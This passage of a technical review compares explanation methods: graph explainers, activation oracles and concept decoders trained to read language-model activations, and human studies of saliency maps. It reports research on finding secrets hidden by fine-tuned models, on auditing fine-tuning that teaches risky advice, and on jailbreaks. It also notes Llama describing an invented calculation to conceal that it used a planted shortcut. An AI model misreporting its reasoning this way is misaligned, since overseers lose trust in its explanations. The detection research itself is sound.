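| ContraLSP | 0.158 | 0.970 | 0.851 |

The fitted masks are much closer to the marked answer. Jang and colleagues reply that a network need not rely on the values that generated the label. Their point is stronger than usual here, because the network isn't given the hidden state and has to infer it from the measurements, including the two that don't set the label. The marked answer omits those two, so a faithful explanation could score lower for including them, just as a selector scored higher for leaving out troponin. Averaging over cut-offs also favors masks whose values are nearly all 0 or 1. LIME did badly on the hospital data but almost matched integrated gradients on CPD here, so its rank also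 depends on the data.

### PGExplainer: a network that selects edges

A graph consists of nodes joined by edges, such as atoms joined by bonds or web pages joined by links. A graph neural network classifies a node or a whole graph by passing information along the edges, and an explanation is usually the small set of edges that mattered most. GNNExplainer, from 2019, fits a new edge mask to each prediction. Luo, Cheng and colleagues (2020) replaced this fitting with one trained network, PGExplainer, in *Parameterized Explainer for Graph Neural Network*.

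PGExplainer reads the target model's internal vectors $z_i$ and $z_j$ for the two ends of an edge and gives the edge a score:

$$\omega_{ij} = \text{MLP}_\Psi\big([z_i;\, z_j]\big)$$

The parameters $\Psi$ are the same for all edges and all graphs. To explain the label of a single node, the network also receives that node's vector, since an edge can matter to one node and not to another. Training then goes as follows:

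1. For each edge, draw a random number $\epsilon$ between 0 and 1 and compute a soft weight, $\hat e_{ij} = \sigma\big((\log \epsilon - \log(1-\epsilon) + \omega_{ij})/\tau\big)$, where $\sigma$ is the logistic function.
2. Run the frozen target model on the graph with these weights on its edges.
3. Measure the cross-entropy between this prediction and the prediction for the full graph.
4. Adjust $\Psi$ to lower the cross-entropy, summed over many graphs.

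As the temperature $\tau$ approaches zero, the weights become 0 or 1, and an edge with a score of 2 is kept in about 88% of the draws. Steps 3 and 4 need a further term, because keeping the whole graph would reproduce the prediction perfectly. *Explainability in subgraphs-enhanced Graph Neural Networks* (2022) describes this term as an L1 penalty on the total edge weight. No predictor is trained alongside PGExplainer, so none learns to decode information from which edges it selects.

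Luo and colleagues report that their method improves AUC by up to 24.7% over the leading baseline at explaining graph classification. AUC here measures how well the edge scores separate the edges of a structure designated as correct, such as the NO₂ group in molecules that cause mutations, from all other edges.

*On Explainability of Graph Neural Networks via Subgraph Explorations* (2021) introduced SubgraphX, which explores each graph's candidate subgraphs with a tree search and scores them by Shapley values. In one comparison, its fidelity (the drop in the prediction when the explanation is removed) was 0.55, against 0.19 for GNNExplainer and 0.18 for PGExplainer. On the synthetic BA-Shape data, PGExplainer did slightly better than SubgraphX.

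### GraphFramEx: gradients and occlusion on real graphs

In *GraphFramEx* (2022), Amara, Ying and colleagues compared twelve explainers of node labels, including PGExplainer, gradient saliency, integrated gradients and occlusion. They explained 100 test nodes per dataset, with five random seeds. $\text{Fid}_+$ records how often the label changes when the explanation's edges go, and $\text{Fid}_-$ how often it changes when only those edges stay. The *characterization score* combines them, here with equal weights:

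$$\text{charact} = \frac{2\,\text{Fid}_+\,(1 - \text{Fid}_-)}{\text{Fid}_+ + (1 - \text{Fid}_-)}$$

An explanation with $\text{Fid}_+ = 0.2$ and $\text{Fid}_- = 0.1$ scores 0.33, although the average of $\text{Fid}_+$ and $1 - \text{Fid}_-$ is 0.55. An explainer therefore scores low if it finds one sufficient set of edges but misses an equally good one elsewhere.

On ten real datasets, with explanations of ten edges, gradient saliency had the highest average score and was the fastest method, though no method led on every dimension. Gradient methods as a group did better than perturbation methods, among which Amara and colleagues include occlusion, GNNExplainer and PGExplainer. The average combines scores for explaining the model's prediction and for explaining the true label, so only part of it measures faithfulness to the model.

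The best method depended on the data. On synthetic graphs, where the answer is a small pattern such as a five-node "house" attached to a larger graph, personalised PageRank did best. It scores edges by a random walk that keeps returning to the node being explained, and it does not use the target model. It succeeds because the designated answer is simply the node's surroundings. Most earlier papers on graph explainers, including PGExplainer's, had relied on such data.

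*BAGEL* (2022), another benchmark, found nearly the opposite for gradients. On node classification, they had the lowest RDT-Fidelity, which measures how often the prediction stays the same when everything outside the selected part of the input is replaced with random values. The choice of data can't explain the conflict, because BAGEL's citation networks, Cora, CiteSeer and PubMed, are also among GraphFramEx's ten datasets. The two studies used different measures and different removal rules, and they don't separate the effects of these differences. Zorro scored highest in BAGEL, at about 0.97, but it searches for explanations with high RDT-Fidelity. On whole-graph classification, most methods in BAGEL, including gradients, did fairly well. In another of its tests, GNNExplainer had the worst sufficiency and comprehensiveness.

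A gradient method has no stable rank, even on a single measure. *Explaining the Explainers in Graph Neural Networks* (2022) tested integrated gradients over edges on synthetic graphs with two classes. With one network design, the method's fidelity was 0.854 for one class and 0.056 for the other. With a different design, the figures were 0.034 and 0.637. Averaging over classes or designs would hide that, with each design, the method works for one class and fails for the other. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) has since proposed another unified framework for evaluating explanations of graph neural networks.

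## Language models trained to explain other models

PGExplainer and the image maskers mark the parts of an input that mattered. Researchers have also trained language models to answer, in words, questions about a target model, such as "Would the answer change without the hint?" They train these explainers to predict facts about the target model that researchers can check. By contrast, the verbalized attributions that Hong and Roth tested came from models that had not been trained to predict such facts.

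### Predicting the result of an erasure

Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, trained explainers to predict what an erasure would do to the target model's answer without carrying it out. Their *input-ablation* task works as follows:

1. Take a multiple-choice question $c$ from MMLU, a collection of exam questions, and add a hint $\tilde x$ that names one of the four options at random, such as "Hint: The answer is B".
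2. Run the target model with and without the hint and record both answers.
3. Show the explainer the question and the hint, and ask how the answer would change if the hint were removed.
4. Train it to reply either that the answer would change to a particular letter or that it would remain a particular letter.

The loss is the ordinary one for language models,

$$\mathcal{L} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{c,\tilde x}\big[\log p_E\big(T(c, \tilde x)\,\big|\,c, \tilde x\big)\big]$$

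where $T(c, \tilde x)$ is the correct reply, which comes from the real erasure. There were 12,642 training examples and 1,395 test examples for each target model. The table shows how often the explainer's whole reply was correct.

| Explainer | Target Qwen3-8B (%) | Target Llama-3.1-8B (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Trained copy of the target | 83.4 | 63.8 |
| The other model, trained | 58.1 | 56.7 |
| The target itself, untrained | 8.9 | 8.1 |

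Training clearly helped. The untrained Qwen predicted a change only 8.6% of the time, although removing the hint changed two thirds of its answers. For both target models, a trained copy of the target also did better than a different model with the same training.

The explainer can't be more accurate than erasure here, because erasure supplies the correct answers. It also saves little computation, since erasure needs only one extra run of a model the same size as the explainer. LIME would add nothing, because with a single removable part its coefficient is the same difference that erasure measures. A gradient method could have been an informative baseline, but Li, Guo and colleagues ran neither gradient saliency nor LIME.

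An explainer that knew Qwen's answers without hints, and predicted a change whenever the hint disagreed, would probably be right about 92% of the time. The hints were random, so about a quarter of them (some 349 of 1,395) named the option Qwen would have chosen anyway, and presumably left its answer unchanged. Qwen's answer stayed the same in 466 cases, so it resisted only about 117 of the other 1,046 hints. A copy of Qwen can mostly work out Qwen's answers without hints by doing the exam questions itself, whereas Llama will often choose differently.

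Llama, which received a weaker hint about "the previous, unrelated question", resisted about half of the hints that contradicted its answer. The same rule would be right only about 62% of the time, so an explainer also has to predict when a hint will change Llama's answer. On that part of the task, where shared exam answers helped least, a copy of Llama had an F1 score of 74.2 and Qwen had 71.3, so the model's advantage at explaining itself was small.

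### Whether a model explains itself best

Li, Guo and colleagues hypothesize that a model trained to explain its own computations does so more accurately than another model trained to explain them, an advantage they call *privileged access*. They also tested this with *activation patching*, which changes the target model's *activations*, the vectors of numbers it computes for each token at each layer. Patching replaces the activation at one point in a sentence such as "Paris is the capital of" with the activation from "Rome is the capital of" and records whether the output changes. The explainer receives the sentence, the location of the replacement and the new activation, and must predict the result.

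In a control for Qwen and Llama, the explainer was trained without the new activation. The table again gives the percentage of completely correct replies.

| Explainer | Target Qwen3-8B (%) | Target Llama-3.1-8B (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Copy of the target | 64.0 | 48.6 |
| Copy of the target, without the activation | 59.9 | 45.2 |
| The other model, with the activation | 54.1 | 41.7 |

Without the activation, the copies scored only three or four points lower and still beat the other model, which had the activation. Most of the copies' advantage therefore came from something other than reading the activation. The sentence listed five possible answers, so a copy could often narrow down the result from what it had in common with the target.

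In the third task, the explainer received only a vector representing a direction in Llama-3.1-8B's activations and had to describe which texts activate it. On a 100-point scale of agreement with existing descriptions, Llama-3.1-8B scored 76.2, the closely related Llama-3-8B 77.0 and Qwen 70.3. The much larger Llama-3.1-70B scored 63.9 when a randomly initialised layer translated the vectors for it, and 74.1 when that layer was first fitted to align the two models' activations. These results support using a copy of the target or a close relative as the explainer. Such models probably do better because their activations already have a compatible format.

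### Activation Oracles

In December 2025, two groups presented explainers that read activations and answer a wide range of questions about them. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, started from a copy of the target model and fine-tuned it with LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones fixed. The oracle's prompt contains a question and a row of placeholder tokens, one for each activation from the target. After the oracle's second layer, the method adds each activation $v_i$ to the oracle's own activation $h_i$ at the matching placeholder:

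$$h_i' = h_i + \|h_i\|\,\frac{v_i}{\|v_i\|}$$

The scaling gives the added vector the same length as $h_i$, so the oracle receives the activation's direction but not its size. For example, if $h_i = (3, 4)$, which has length 5, then $v_i = (0, 20)$ and $v_i = (0, 2)$ are both scaled to $(0, 5)$, and the result is $(3, 9)$ in either case.

The oracle trained on about a million examples of three tasks. In the first, taken from a 2024 method called LatentQA, it answers questions about the target's instructions, such as what tone the target was told to use. In the second, it answers yes-or-no questions from seven classification datasets. In the third, it receives the activations of up to 20 consecutive tokens and predicts the tokens just before or after them, which needs no labels. Training the Qwen3-8B oracle took ten hours on one H100 graphics card.

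The main tests used models fine-tuned to keep a secret. In *Taboo*, each of 20 models helps the user guess a secret word but never writes it. Karvonen and colleagues fed the target's activations to the oracle and asked it for the word. The oracle was right 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method based on the model's internals. Always guessing the same word would score about 5% if the 20 models counted equally. On another task, where the target follows a coded instruction without revealing it, the oracle scored 59% and the best earlier method 52%.

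The oracle was trained only on activations from the original models, so its success on fine-tuned ones shows that it generalises. On two of the three secret-keeping tasks, it also matched or beat methods that only prompt the target. The comparison seems fair in the amount of tuning, since the oracle used the better of two handwritten questions, chosen on separate validation prompts, while the earlier methods used hand-optimised procedures of up to four steps.

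In a fourth test, an auditing agent had to find out how fine-tuning had changed a model, for example by teaching it to give risky financial advice. The oracle received the difference between the activations of the fine-tuned and original models. Using the oracle's answers, the agent scored an average of 2 out of 5, the score for identifying the subject of the fine-tuning. An existing method that required tuning for each task did equally well.

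### Predictive Concept Decoders

An oracle's answer comes with no indication of what in the activations led to it. Huang, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Concept Decoders*, addressed this by inserting a bottleneck. An encoder holds a dictionary of 32,768 *concepts*, each a direction in the target's activations, and keeps only the 16 that respond most strongly to each token:

$$a' = W_{\text{emb}}\,\text{TopK}\big(W_{\text{enc}}\,a + b_{\text{enc}}\big)$$

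Here $a$ is the activation, and TopK sets all but the 16 largest values to zero. The decoder, a copy of the target model fine-tuned with LoRA, receives $a'$ and a question and writes the answer. The encoder does not receive the question, so its concepts have to be useful for many questions.

The encoder and decoder first train together on 48-token passages of web text. The target model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, reads the first 32 tokens, the encoder compresses the activations from the second 16, and the decoder learns to predict the actual last 16 tokens of the passage. Huang and colleagues also tried training the decoder to match the target's own predictions, but this worked slightly worse. They then freeze the encoder and train the decoder to answer questions about what the target has assumed about a user.

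After training on 72 million tokens, the decoder was about as accurate as a LatentQA model at detecting assumptions about users' age and gender, two attributes left out of its fine-tuning. The bottleneck therefore hardly reduced accuracy on this task. A harder test used *jailbreaks*, prompts that trick a model into giving dangerous instructions. When the jailbreak was presented as a dream, the decoder identified the harmful subject 50% of the time, while every alternative method scored below 30%. When the request was scattered across a word game, removing the bottleneck more than tripled the decoder's score, so the bottleneck's sixteen concepts per token evidently left out important information.

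The bottleneck lets a reader check which concepts were active for a surprising answer. Llama's refusals of 50 harmful requests usually cited the user's safety, but the decoder's answers mentioned legal liability about half the time. In 48 of the 50 cases, one of the most active concepts had a description that included legal or formal contexts. This is weak support for the decoder's answers about liability, because the same description also covers full stops and references to future events, and Huang and colleagues do not report how often the concept is active for harmless requests.

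In a second example, Llama often answers that 9.11 is greater than 9.9. The decoder attributed such comparisons to "times and dates" about 30% of the time, and concepts related to dates were among the most active in over 90% of cases. This example is stronger than the first because earlier work had found that suppressing neurons related to dates corrects the error, which is experimental evidence that the concept affects the answer.

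### Gradients and LIME as missing baselines

The main experiments with Activation Oracles and Predictive Concept Decoders did not include gradient saliency or LIME, so any comparison with those methods is indirect. Karvonen and colleagues used baselines such as the *logit lens*, which reads an intermediate activation as if it were a prediction of the next word, and *sparse autoencoders*, which break activations into a few learned features. Huang and colleagues compared against sparse autoencoders, LatentQA and asking the target model directly.

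Some tasks don't allow a direct comparison. Gradient saliency, erasure and LIME score the parts of an input, and in Taboo the target model gives hints about a secret word that is not in its input. These methods could show which words of a prompt led the target to give a particular hint, but they could not supply the secret word. An explanation in words can name it, and this advantage doesn't depend on which method is more faithful.

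Other tasks would suit both kinds of method. Huang and colleagues asked Llama for prime numbers that it could not produce unaided, such as the 9,950th, and put the answer in the prompt as a "top-secret shortcut". Their decoder's explanations often mentioned the shortcut, while Llama's own explanations tended to describe a clever but invented calculation. Huang and colleagues could also have tested integrated gradients or erasure on these prompts by checking whether either method gave the shortcut's tokens the highest scores.

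### Answers that do not need the activations

Another weakness of the prime-number test is that the decoder read activations from the message that contained the shortcut. It could therefore have recovered the message's text from the activations and reported the shortcut it found there, which is called *text inversion*. Both the oracle's token-prediction task and the decoder's training on web text reward text inversion. To show that the decoder detects *use* of the shortcut, the test would need prompts with a shortcut that the target ignores.

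*Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) tested how well a model can answer questions used in earlier explainer studies without access to the target model's activations. The questions included, for example, which currency a country uses. A LatentQA model answered from the target's activations, while an ordinary copy of the same language model saw only the original text and the question. Averaged over six kinds of question, both were right 64% of the time with Llama. With Ministral, accuracy was 61% from activations and 68% from text. High accuracy on these questions is therefore not evidence that an explainer reveals how the target works.

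They then checked whether the activations contain enough of the text for inversion. A separate model, trained on 8.8 million passages, reconstructed the prompt from Llama's activations, and ordinary Llama answered from the reconstruction. Its accuracy also averaged 64% across the six kinds of question. Inversion would therefore have been enough to reach the LatentQA model's accuracy, though this doesn't prove that the model worked that way.

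An explainer can also answer from its own general knowledge. If the activations it is given represent France and the question is about the currency, it can answer "the euro" whether or not the target model has learned this. Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues tested for this by using explainer and target models whose knowledge differed. When the explainer had knowledge that the target lacked, it used that knowledge to make up answers.

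Karvonen and colleagues ran a version of this control by fine-tuning target models on biographies of 100 fictional people, then giving them prompts containing only a name. The oracle had never seen the biographies, so it could answer a question about the person's favourite food only by reading the activations or by guessing. The oracles for openly available models answered correctly about 14% of the time, compared with about 5% for the same models without oracle training. The oracle for Claude Haiku 3.5 reached 35%. These results suggest that the oracles get some information from the activations, but the open target models answered correctly over 80% of the time when asked directly.

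*Building Better Activation Oracles* (Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues, 2026) tries to control for what can be inferred from the text when creating training questions. A language model splits the target's written reasoning in two and writes a question about the second part that should be hard to answer from the text of the first part but plausibly answerable from the target's activations on it. Replacing LatentQA's questions with these raised the oracle's score on the paper's new benchmark from 0.244 to 0.310, where 0 is chance, and further changes raised it to 0.435. A text-only baseline is still necessary because the language model writing the questions may misjudge what the text reveals.

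In one test, the original oracle had to explain why Qwen3-8B was about to abandon a line of reasoning and go back. The text-only baseline was Qwen itself, given the full text and the same question. The oracle scored 2.10 out of 5 with the activations of the last 50 tokens, which was better than the baseline, but only 1.26 with the final token's activation alone. A comparison with a text-only baseline can therefore depend on how many activations the oracle receives.

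The choice of score also affects the results. In a test for flattery in the target's reasoning, the original oracle had an accuracy of 50%, no better than chance, because it answered "No" almost regardless of the question. Yet the probability it gave to "Yes" was higher for a random positive case than for a random negative one 83% of the time. For narrower tasks, Bauer and colleagues found that even oracles with task-specific training consistently failed to beat a *linear probe*, a simple classifier fitted to the activations.

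### Confidence and blind spots

Oracles also give many wrong answers, and Karvonen and colleagues note that theirs had no training in expressing uncertainty. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (Galke Poech, 2026) tested four oracles on secret words that only the activations could reveal, and the oracles got between 17% and 65% of samples right. Bauer and colleagues suggest asking the same question ten times and keeping the answer only if at least eight replies agree. On Taboo, this raised accuracy from 46.6% to 94.3%, but only 19.4% of cases still had an answer.

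Agreement is less reassuring if the oracle has learned to overlook something. In July 2026, Bersia and Gaintseva reported in *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* that extra training can cause this. They fine-tuned copies of Qwen3-8B to give hints about one of five secret words (leaf, moon, wave, flag and book) without writing it. They then trained an oracle on each copy's activations, using the same questions for every oracle, so that only the model supplying the activations differed.

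One might expect an oracle trained on the "leaf" model to be especially good at finding "leaf". It was worse. These are the averages for the cooperative models, which had trained only on Taboo data and gave helpful hints:

| Oracle's training activations | Exact word (%) | Exact word or a close associate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 94 | 99 |
| Model with a different secret word | 71 | 86 |
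| Model with the same secret word | 35 | 51 |

The blind spot depended on which model the oracle was trained on, not on which model it was examining. When a target model had both "leaf" and "moon" as secret words, an oracle trained on the "leaf" model gave "leaf" a low probability and "moon" a much higher one. An oracle trained on the "moon" model did the reverse. A plausible cause is that traces of the secret word were present throughout the training activations but seldom helped answer a training question, so the oracle learned to ignore them.

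The oracle's activations apparently still contained the information. A linear probe could identify the word from them far more often than chance, though it may partly have detected which fine-tuned model they came from. There is more direct evidence in the finding that removing the oracle's learned changes from layers 18 to 23 raised the probability of the correct word more than removing them from any other range of layers. The blind spot therefore came at least partly from a change in how the oracle turned its activations into an answer.

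The experiments covered one kind of model and five words, and the differences were smaller for models trained to refuse questions about their secret. For these tasks, it is safer to train the oracle on the original model and then apply it to the fine-tuned copies, as Karvonen and colleagues did. Bersia and Gaintseva also found that the affected oracles often put most of their probability on a wrong word. Repeated sampling could produce the same wrong answer each time, and a filter based on agreement would keep it.

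## Whether the explanations help people

Most of the comparisons so far scored explanations by computer. In the others, radiologists ranked selected regions of X-rays, crowd workers guessed labels from the ten words L2X selected, and volunteers ranked SMaT's maps. These studies measured different things. An explanation can be judged by whether people prefer it, whether it helps them predict what the target model will do, or whether it helps them do a task better, such as diagnosing a patient or choosing a model to deploy. An explanation that does well on one measure can do badly on another.

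### Preferring an explanation

In *Bounded logit attention* (2021), Baumhauer, Slijepcevic and Zeppelzauer presented a learned explainer, derived from L2X, that selects a variable number of image regions. They showed 62 volunteers pairs of explanations and asked which of two "systems" behaved more reasonably. The volunteers chose the learned explainer 71% of the time and Grad-CAM 14%. They picked an explanation borrowed from another image only 6% of the time, so they weren't choosing carelessly.

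People clearly preferred the learned explainer to Grad-CAM, but the question they were asked measured only plausibility. *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026) asked 65 graduate students to rate gradient maps on whether the maps gave enough information and whether they inspired trust in the classification. These ratings also can't show whether the students understood the classifier any better.

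### Predicting a model from text and tables

In *Evaluating Explainable AI*, Hase and Bansal (2020) collected both ratings and predictions from 32 undergraduates who had taken a course in computer science or statistics. The target models classified sentences from film reviews as positive or negative and used census records to predict whether a person earned over $50,000.

Two tests measured whether explanations helped people predict the model's output. In *forward simulation*, participants studied 16 examples with the model's predictions, then predicted its output on new inputs. They studied the same examples again with explanations and repeated the test, which didn't show explanations. In *counterfactual simulation*, they saw an input and the model's prediction, then predicted its output on an edited version, first without an explanation of the original prediction and then with one. Correct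 and incorrect model predictions were equally common, so guessing the true label gave no advantage.

The table combines the two tests, with changes in accuracy in percentage points and ratings out of 7. "Decision boundary" shows edits that would reverse the prediction, and "Prototype" is a classifier that points to a similar known case.

| Explanation | Reviews, change | Census, change | Reviews, rating | Census, rating |
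|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | +1.0 | +11.3 | 4.78 | 5.36 |
| Anchors | +1.7 | +5.0 | 3.86 | 4.99 |
| Prototype | +3.7 | +1.7 | 4.45 | 4.20 |
| Decision boundary | −1.9 | +5.3 | 3.85 | 4.61 |
| All four combined | +3.8 | +0.3 | 4.47 | 5.10 |

Only LIME's gain on census data was statistically significant (p = 0.014), and it would not remain significant after a Bonferroni correction for the ten comparisons in the table. The margins of error were 9 to 13 points, so the study could easily have missed moderate benefits. In the counterfactual test alone, Prototype raised accuracy by 9.5 points (p = 0.032).

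Hase and Bansal found no evidence that ratings predict how much an explanation helps, though they don't claim to have ruled out a link. On census data, the combined explanation had the second-highest rating but almost no effect on accuracy. Across individual answers on film reviews, a rating of 5 instead of 4 was associated with a change in accuracy of between −2.9 and +5.2 points.

### Predicting an image classifier

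Alqaraawi, Schuessler and colleagues (2020) found in *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks* that saliency maps helped people notice some of the image features a network responds to, but gave them very limited help in predicting its output on new images.

Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, ran a much larger test, with 1,150 online participants. They object that Hase and Bansal's participants were always tested without explanations first, so practice could account for some of the improvement. Their own study assigned each person to only one condition. Each of its three rounds had five training images with explanations and seven test images without them. A control group saw maps that highlight eye-catching parts of an image without using the classifier.

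The *utility* of an explanation method is the accuracy of people who trained with it, divided by the accuracy of people who trained without explanations:

$$\text{Utility} = \frac{P(\text{prediction matches } f(x) \mid \text{trained with explanations})}{P(\text{prediction matches } f(x) \mid \text{trained without})}$$

A value above 1 means that the explanations helped. The table gives the utility over all three rounds.

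| Maps shown in training | Huskies and wolves | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 1.34 | 1.10 | 0.90 |
| Occlusion | 1.22 | 1.10 | 0.92 |
| SmoothGrad | 1.20 | 1.13 | 0.93 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.15 | 1.11 | 0.98 |
| Gradient | 1.06 | 1.13 | 1.00 |
| Gradient × input | 1.06 | 1.05 | 0.95 |
| Control map | 0.95 | 1.02 | 0.94 |

A husky classifier relied on the background, such as snow or grass. By the third round, people who had trained with Grad-CAM correctly predicted its output 84.1% of the time, compared with 62.9% for people who had seen no saliency maps. Grad-CAM, occlusion and SmoothGrad all helped significantly on this task. Plain gradients, SmoothGrad and integrated gradients helped significantly on a task with leaves from two plant families. No method helped people predict when a network would confuse kit foxes with red foxes.

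Colin and colleagues suggest that a map shows which parts of an image a classifier uses, but not which features of those parts matter. Highlighted snow is enough to reveal that the husky classifier relies on snow, but a highlighted ear doesn't reveal which ear shape indicates "kit fox". Their finding that maps were less useful when the highlighted regions of the two classes looked alike supports this explanation, though three pairs of classes are too few to settle the matter.

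They also compared utility with faithfulness, as measured by the deletion score. More faithful methods were no more useful to people, and if anything slightly less useful. With only six methods per task, this is weak evidence that faithfulness is harmful, but it doesn't support using the deletion score in place of a human test.

### Choosing between two models

In *Evaluating the Utility of Model Explanations for Model Development* (2023), Im, Andreas and Zhou tested saliency maps on two decisions people make when building models. They recruited 43 people with some machine-learning experience and excluded one who had misunderstood the directions. They randomly assigned each person to one of seven groups of about six. One group saw no explanations. The other six saw SmoothGrad, Grad-CAM or "oracle" maps, either in training only or in both training and the test.

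In the first task, *model selection*, participants compared two networks that were supposed to detect trains and buses. One had trained on correct labels, and the other on images of cars, vans and trucks mislabelled as trains and buses, so it behaved as a car detector. After seeing 32 examples, participants answered three questions about which model to deploy at a station and 12 about which was more likely to classify a given image correctly.

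The second task was counterfactual simulation with a single network. Participants saw the network's prediction for a photograph and had to decide whether the prediction would change if a large rectangle in the photograph were blurred. The table gives their accuracy on both tasks.

| Maps | Model selection (%) | Effect of blurring (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 67.8 | 56.9 |
| SmoothGrad, training only | 80.0 | 65.3 |
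| Grad-CAM, training only | 68.6 | 63.1 |
| Oracle, training only | 72.2 | 54.2 |
| SmoothGrad, training and test | 48.9 | 63.3 |
| Grad-CAM, training and test | 66.7 | 58.3 |
| Oracle, training and test | 75.6 | 68.1 |

No group differed significantly from the group without maps after a correction lowered the threshold to p = 0.0083. The closest to significance was the group that had SmoothGrad maps in both training and the test, which did worse at model selection than the group without maps (p = 0.010) and no better than guessing. But the group that had SmoothGrad maps only in training scored highest, so the maps' effect is hard to separate from differences between a few individuals. The paper's 95% margins of 9 to 12 points match a calculation that treats every answer as independent. Each participant gave many answers, so the real uncertainty is probably larger.

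### What the oracle maps show

Im and colleagues designed the oracle maps to reveal the answers. For model selection, the maps followed three rules:

- If a model detected a train or bus, its map highlighted a vehicle, or a rectangular region if there was no vehicle.
- If it detected neither, its map highlighted some other object.
- If both models made the same prediction, the more confident one had the brighter map.

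The difference between the two maps always indicated the correct answer, so anyone who knew the rules could have scored 100%. People who had the maps during the test scored 75.6%, only 7.8 points more than people without maps. The remaining errors must have come from how people read the maps, and a more faithful explainer, learned or not, could not have given them more information about the answer.

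The oracle therefore sets an upper limit on the information in a map, but a less informative map could have helped more if it was easier to read. Participants had to work out the rules from examples, and their interpretations varied widely, so a written key to the oracle could also have helped more. Even if every answer is treated as independent, the 95% interval for the oracle's effect runs from about −5 to +21 points, so a large benefit is still possible.

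In the blurring task, the oracle was less direct. It highlighted a vehicle when the network had detected a train or bus, and scattered the highlights at random otherwise. Random highlights meant that blurring would not change the prediction, but a highlighted vehicle didn't show whether the blur covered enough of the vehicle to change it.

Participants also described the models in their own words. In the model selection task, 41.7% of people with oracle maps mentioned that one model mistook other vehicles for trains and buses, compared with 16.7% of people without maps and 12.5% of people with SmoothGrad or Grad-CAM. In the blurring task, maps seem to have distracted people from the simple pattern that negative predictions didn't change. Without maps, 83.3% noticed this, compared with 33.3% with oracle maps and 12.5% with the real maps. Im and colleagues conclude that explanations helped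 people describe the models, but these figures support that only for oracle maps in the model selection task.

Other evidence on whether explanations help people perform tasks is mixed. In *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration* (2025), experts given concept-based explanations were 75% accurate without saliency maps and 81.7% accurate with them. The sample was too small for the difference to be significant (p = 0.09). A systematic review, *How explainable AI affects human performance* (2024), found that other types of explanation usually outperformed saliency maps.

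### A trained explainer tested on people

No controlled study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have compared a learned explainer with gradients or LIME on how well people predict a model's output or perform a task. Arora, Pruthi and colleagues (2021) ran the nearest test in *Explain, Edit, and Understand*, using a BERT classifier that separates genuine hotel reviews from fake ones, a task people can barely do themselves. They trained a linear model to imitate BERT and used its coefficients to highlight words. The linear model resembles a learned explainer, except that it gives a word the same coefficient in every review.

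Participants guessed the classifier's prediction for each review, then had three minutes to edit the review to lower the classifier's confidence without changing the hotel experience it described. During training, they could watch the prediction and the highlights change as they typed, but the test had no highlights.

None of the explanations clearly helped people guess the verdict. LIME and integrated gradients also did not improve people's edits in the test, but the linear model's coefficients, shown with a list of its strongest words, improved them significantly. The list may explain part of the advantage, and a word with a fixed weight is easier to remember than one whose highlighting changes from review to review.

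A separate experiment used a linear classifier. During training, highlights based on its coefficients raised the share of reviews that participants could flip from 8.2% to 36.7%. In the test, which had no highlights, these participants flipped 16.0% of reviews, compared with 15.0% for people who had never seen highlights. Explanations can therefore help people a lot while they are visible but teach them little that lasts.

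### Changing only the correctness of a map

Studies that compare existing methods can't isolate the effect of faithfulness, because the heatmaps also differ in sharpness, size and complexity. In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) varied only the heatmaps' accuracy. They simulated an AI that classified wavy curves by whether a particular stretch contained a peak or a valley. Similar peaks and valleys elsewhere made that stretch hard to find without a heatmap. The heatmap showed where to look but did not reveal the class.

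Each of the 200 participants saw 20 training curves with feedback and 20 test curves without feedback, all with heatmaps. For some groups, Baer and colleagues shifted the highlighted region sideways so that it only partly overlapped the correct one.

| Overlap with the correct region (%) | Predictions correct (%) |
|---|---|
| 100 | 69.0 |
| 85 | 62.5 |
| 70 | 54.4 |
| 55 | 52.5 |

Correctness matters, since people given maps with 70% overlap did significantly worse than people given maps with 85% or 100%. But the difference between 85% and 100% was inconclusive, and going from 70% to 55% made no meaningful difference. Making an explanation more faithful might therefore help people a lot or not at all, depending on how faithful it already was. Even with perfect maps, many people scored near the 50% expected from guessing, and only 14 of 51 correctly described what the AI was looking for.

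That study used no trained model and no real explanation method. *What Makes for a Good Saliency Map?* (Kares, Speith and Zhang, 2025) compared real maps from LIME, Grad-CAM and guided backpropagation. The best method depended on whether the maps were judged by users' ratings, users' performance or automatic scores.

### Why insertion scores and student models are poor substitutes

Because an insertion score reflects only the ranking of the pixels, maps that look different can score the same. If one map gives three regions scores of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 and another gives them 0.9, 0.2 and 0.1, a viewer sees three bright regions in the first map and one in the second. The insertion score is also weak evidence of whether a person can recognise what matters in the highlighted regions.

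Student models come closer to measuring understanding, but they don't learn the way people do. SMaT's smallest film-review experiment gave its students 500 examples and adjusted their attention directly, whereas Hase and Bansal's participants saw 16 examples and had trouble remembering what they had learned. A student can also pick up patterns that mean nothing to a person, as Treviso and Martins found when their linear model predicted the classifier's output from the trained explainer's words far more accurately than people did.

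Hong and Roth say it is an open question how closely a language model's predictions match human thinking when it takes the role of the student. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) warns that such simulators can make their predictions without using the explanation.

### An experiment that would test the link

A direct test would randomly assign people to see explanations from a learned explainer, gradients or LIME, or no explanation, all for the same target model. Another group would see maps from an explainer trained on a randomised copy of that model, to control for the effect of seeing any map at all. All maps would use the same colours and highlight the same share of the image.

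Participants would predict the model's output on new inputs, half of which the model gets wrong, and then do a practical task such as model selection. Testing them with and without explanations, as *CoAX* (2026) did with predictions from tabular data, would show how much the explanations help while people can see them and how much people retain afterwards. The researchers would also record each method's insertion score and the accuracy of a student model trained on its explanations.

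With only three explanation methods, though, such an experiment couldn't show whether higher scores lead to better results for people. To test this, researchers could save copies of one learned explainer at several stages of training and give each copy's maps to a different group. The copies would have different insertion scores, but their maps would look more alike than maps from different methods. If people's accuracy did not rise with the score, that would be good evidence against using the score to predict how much an explanation helps people.

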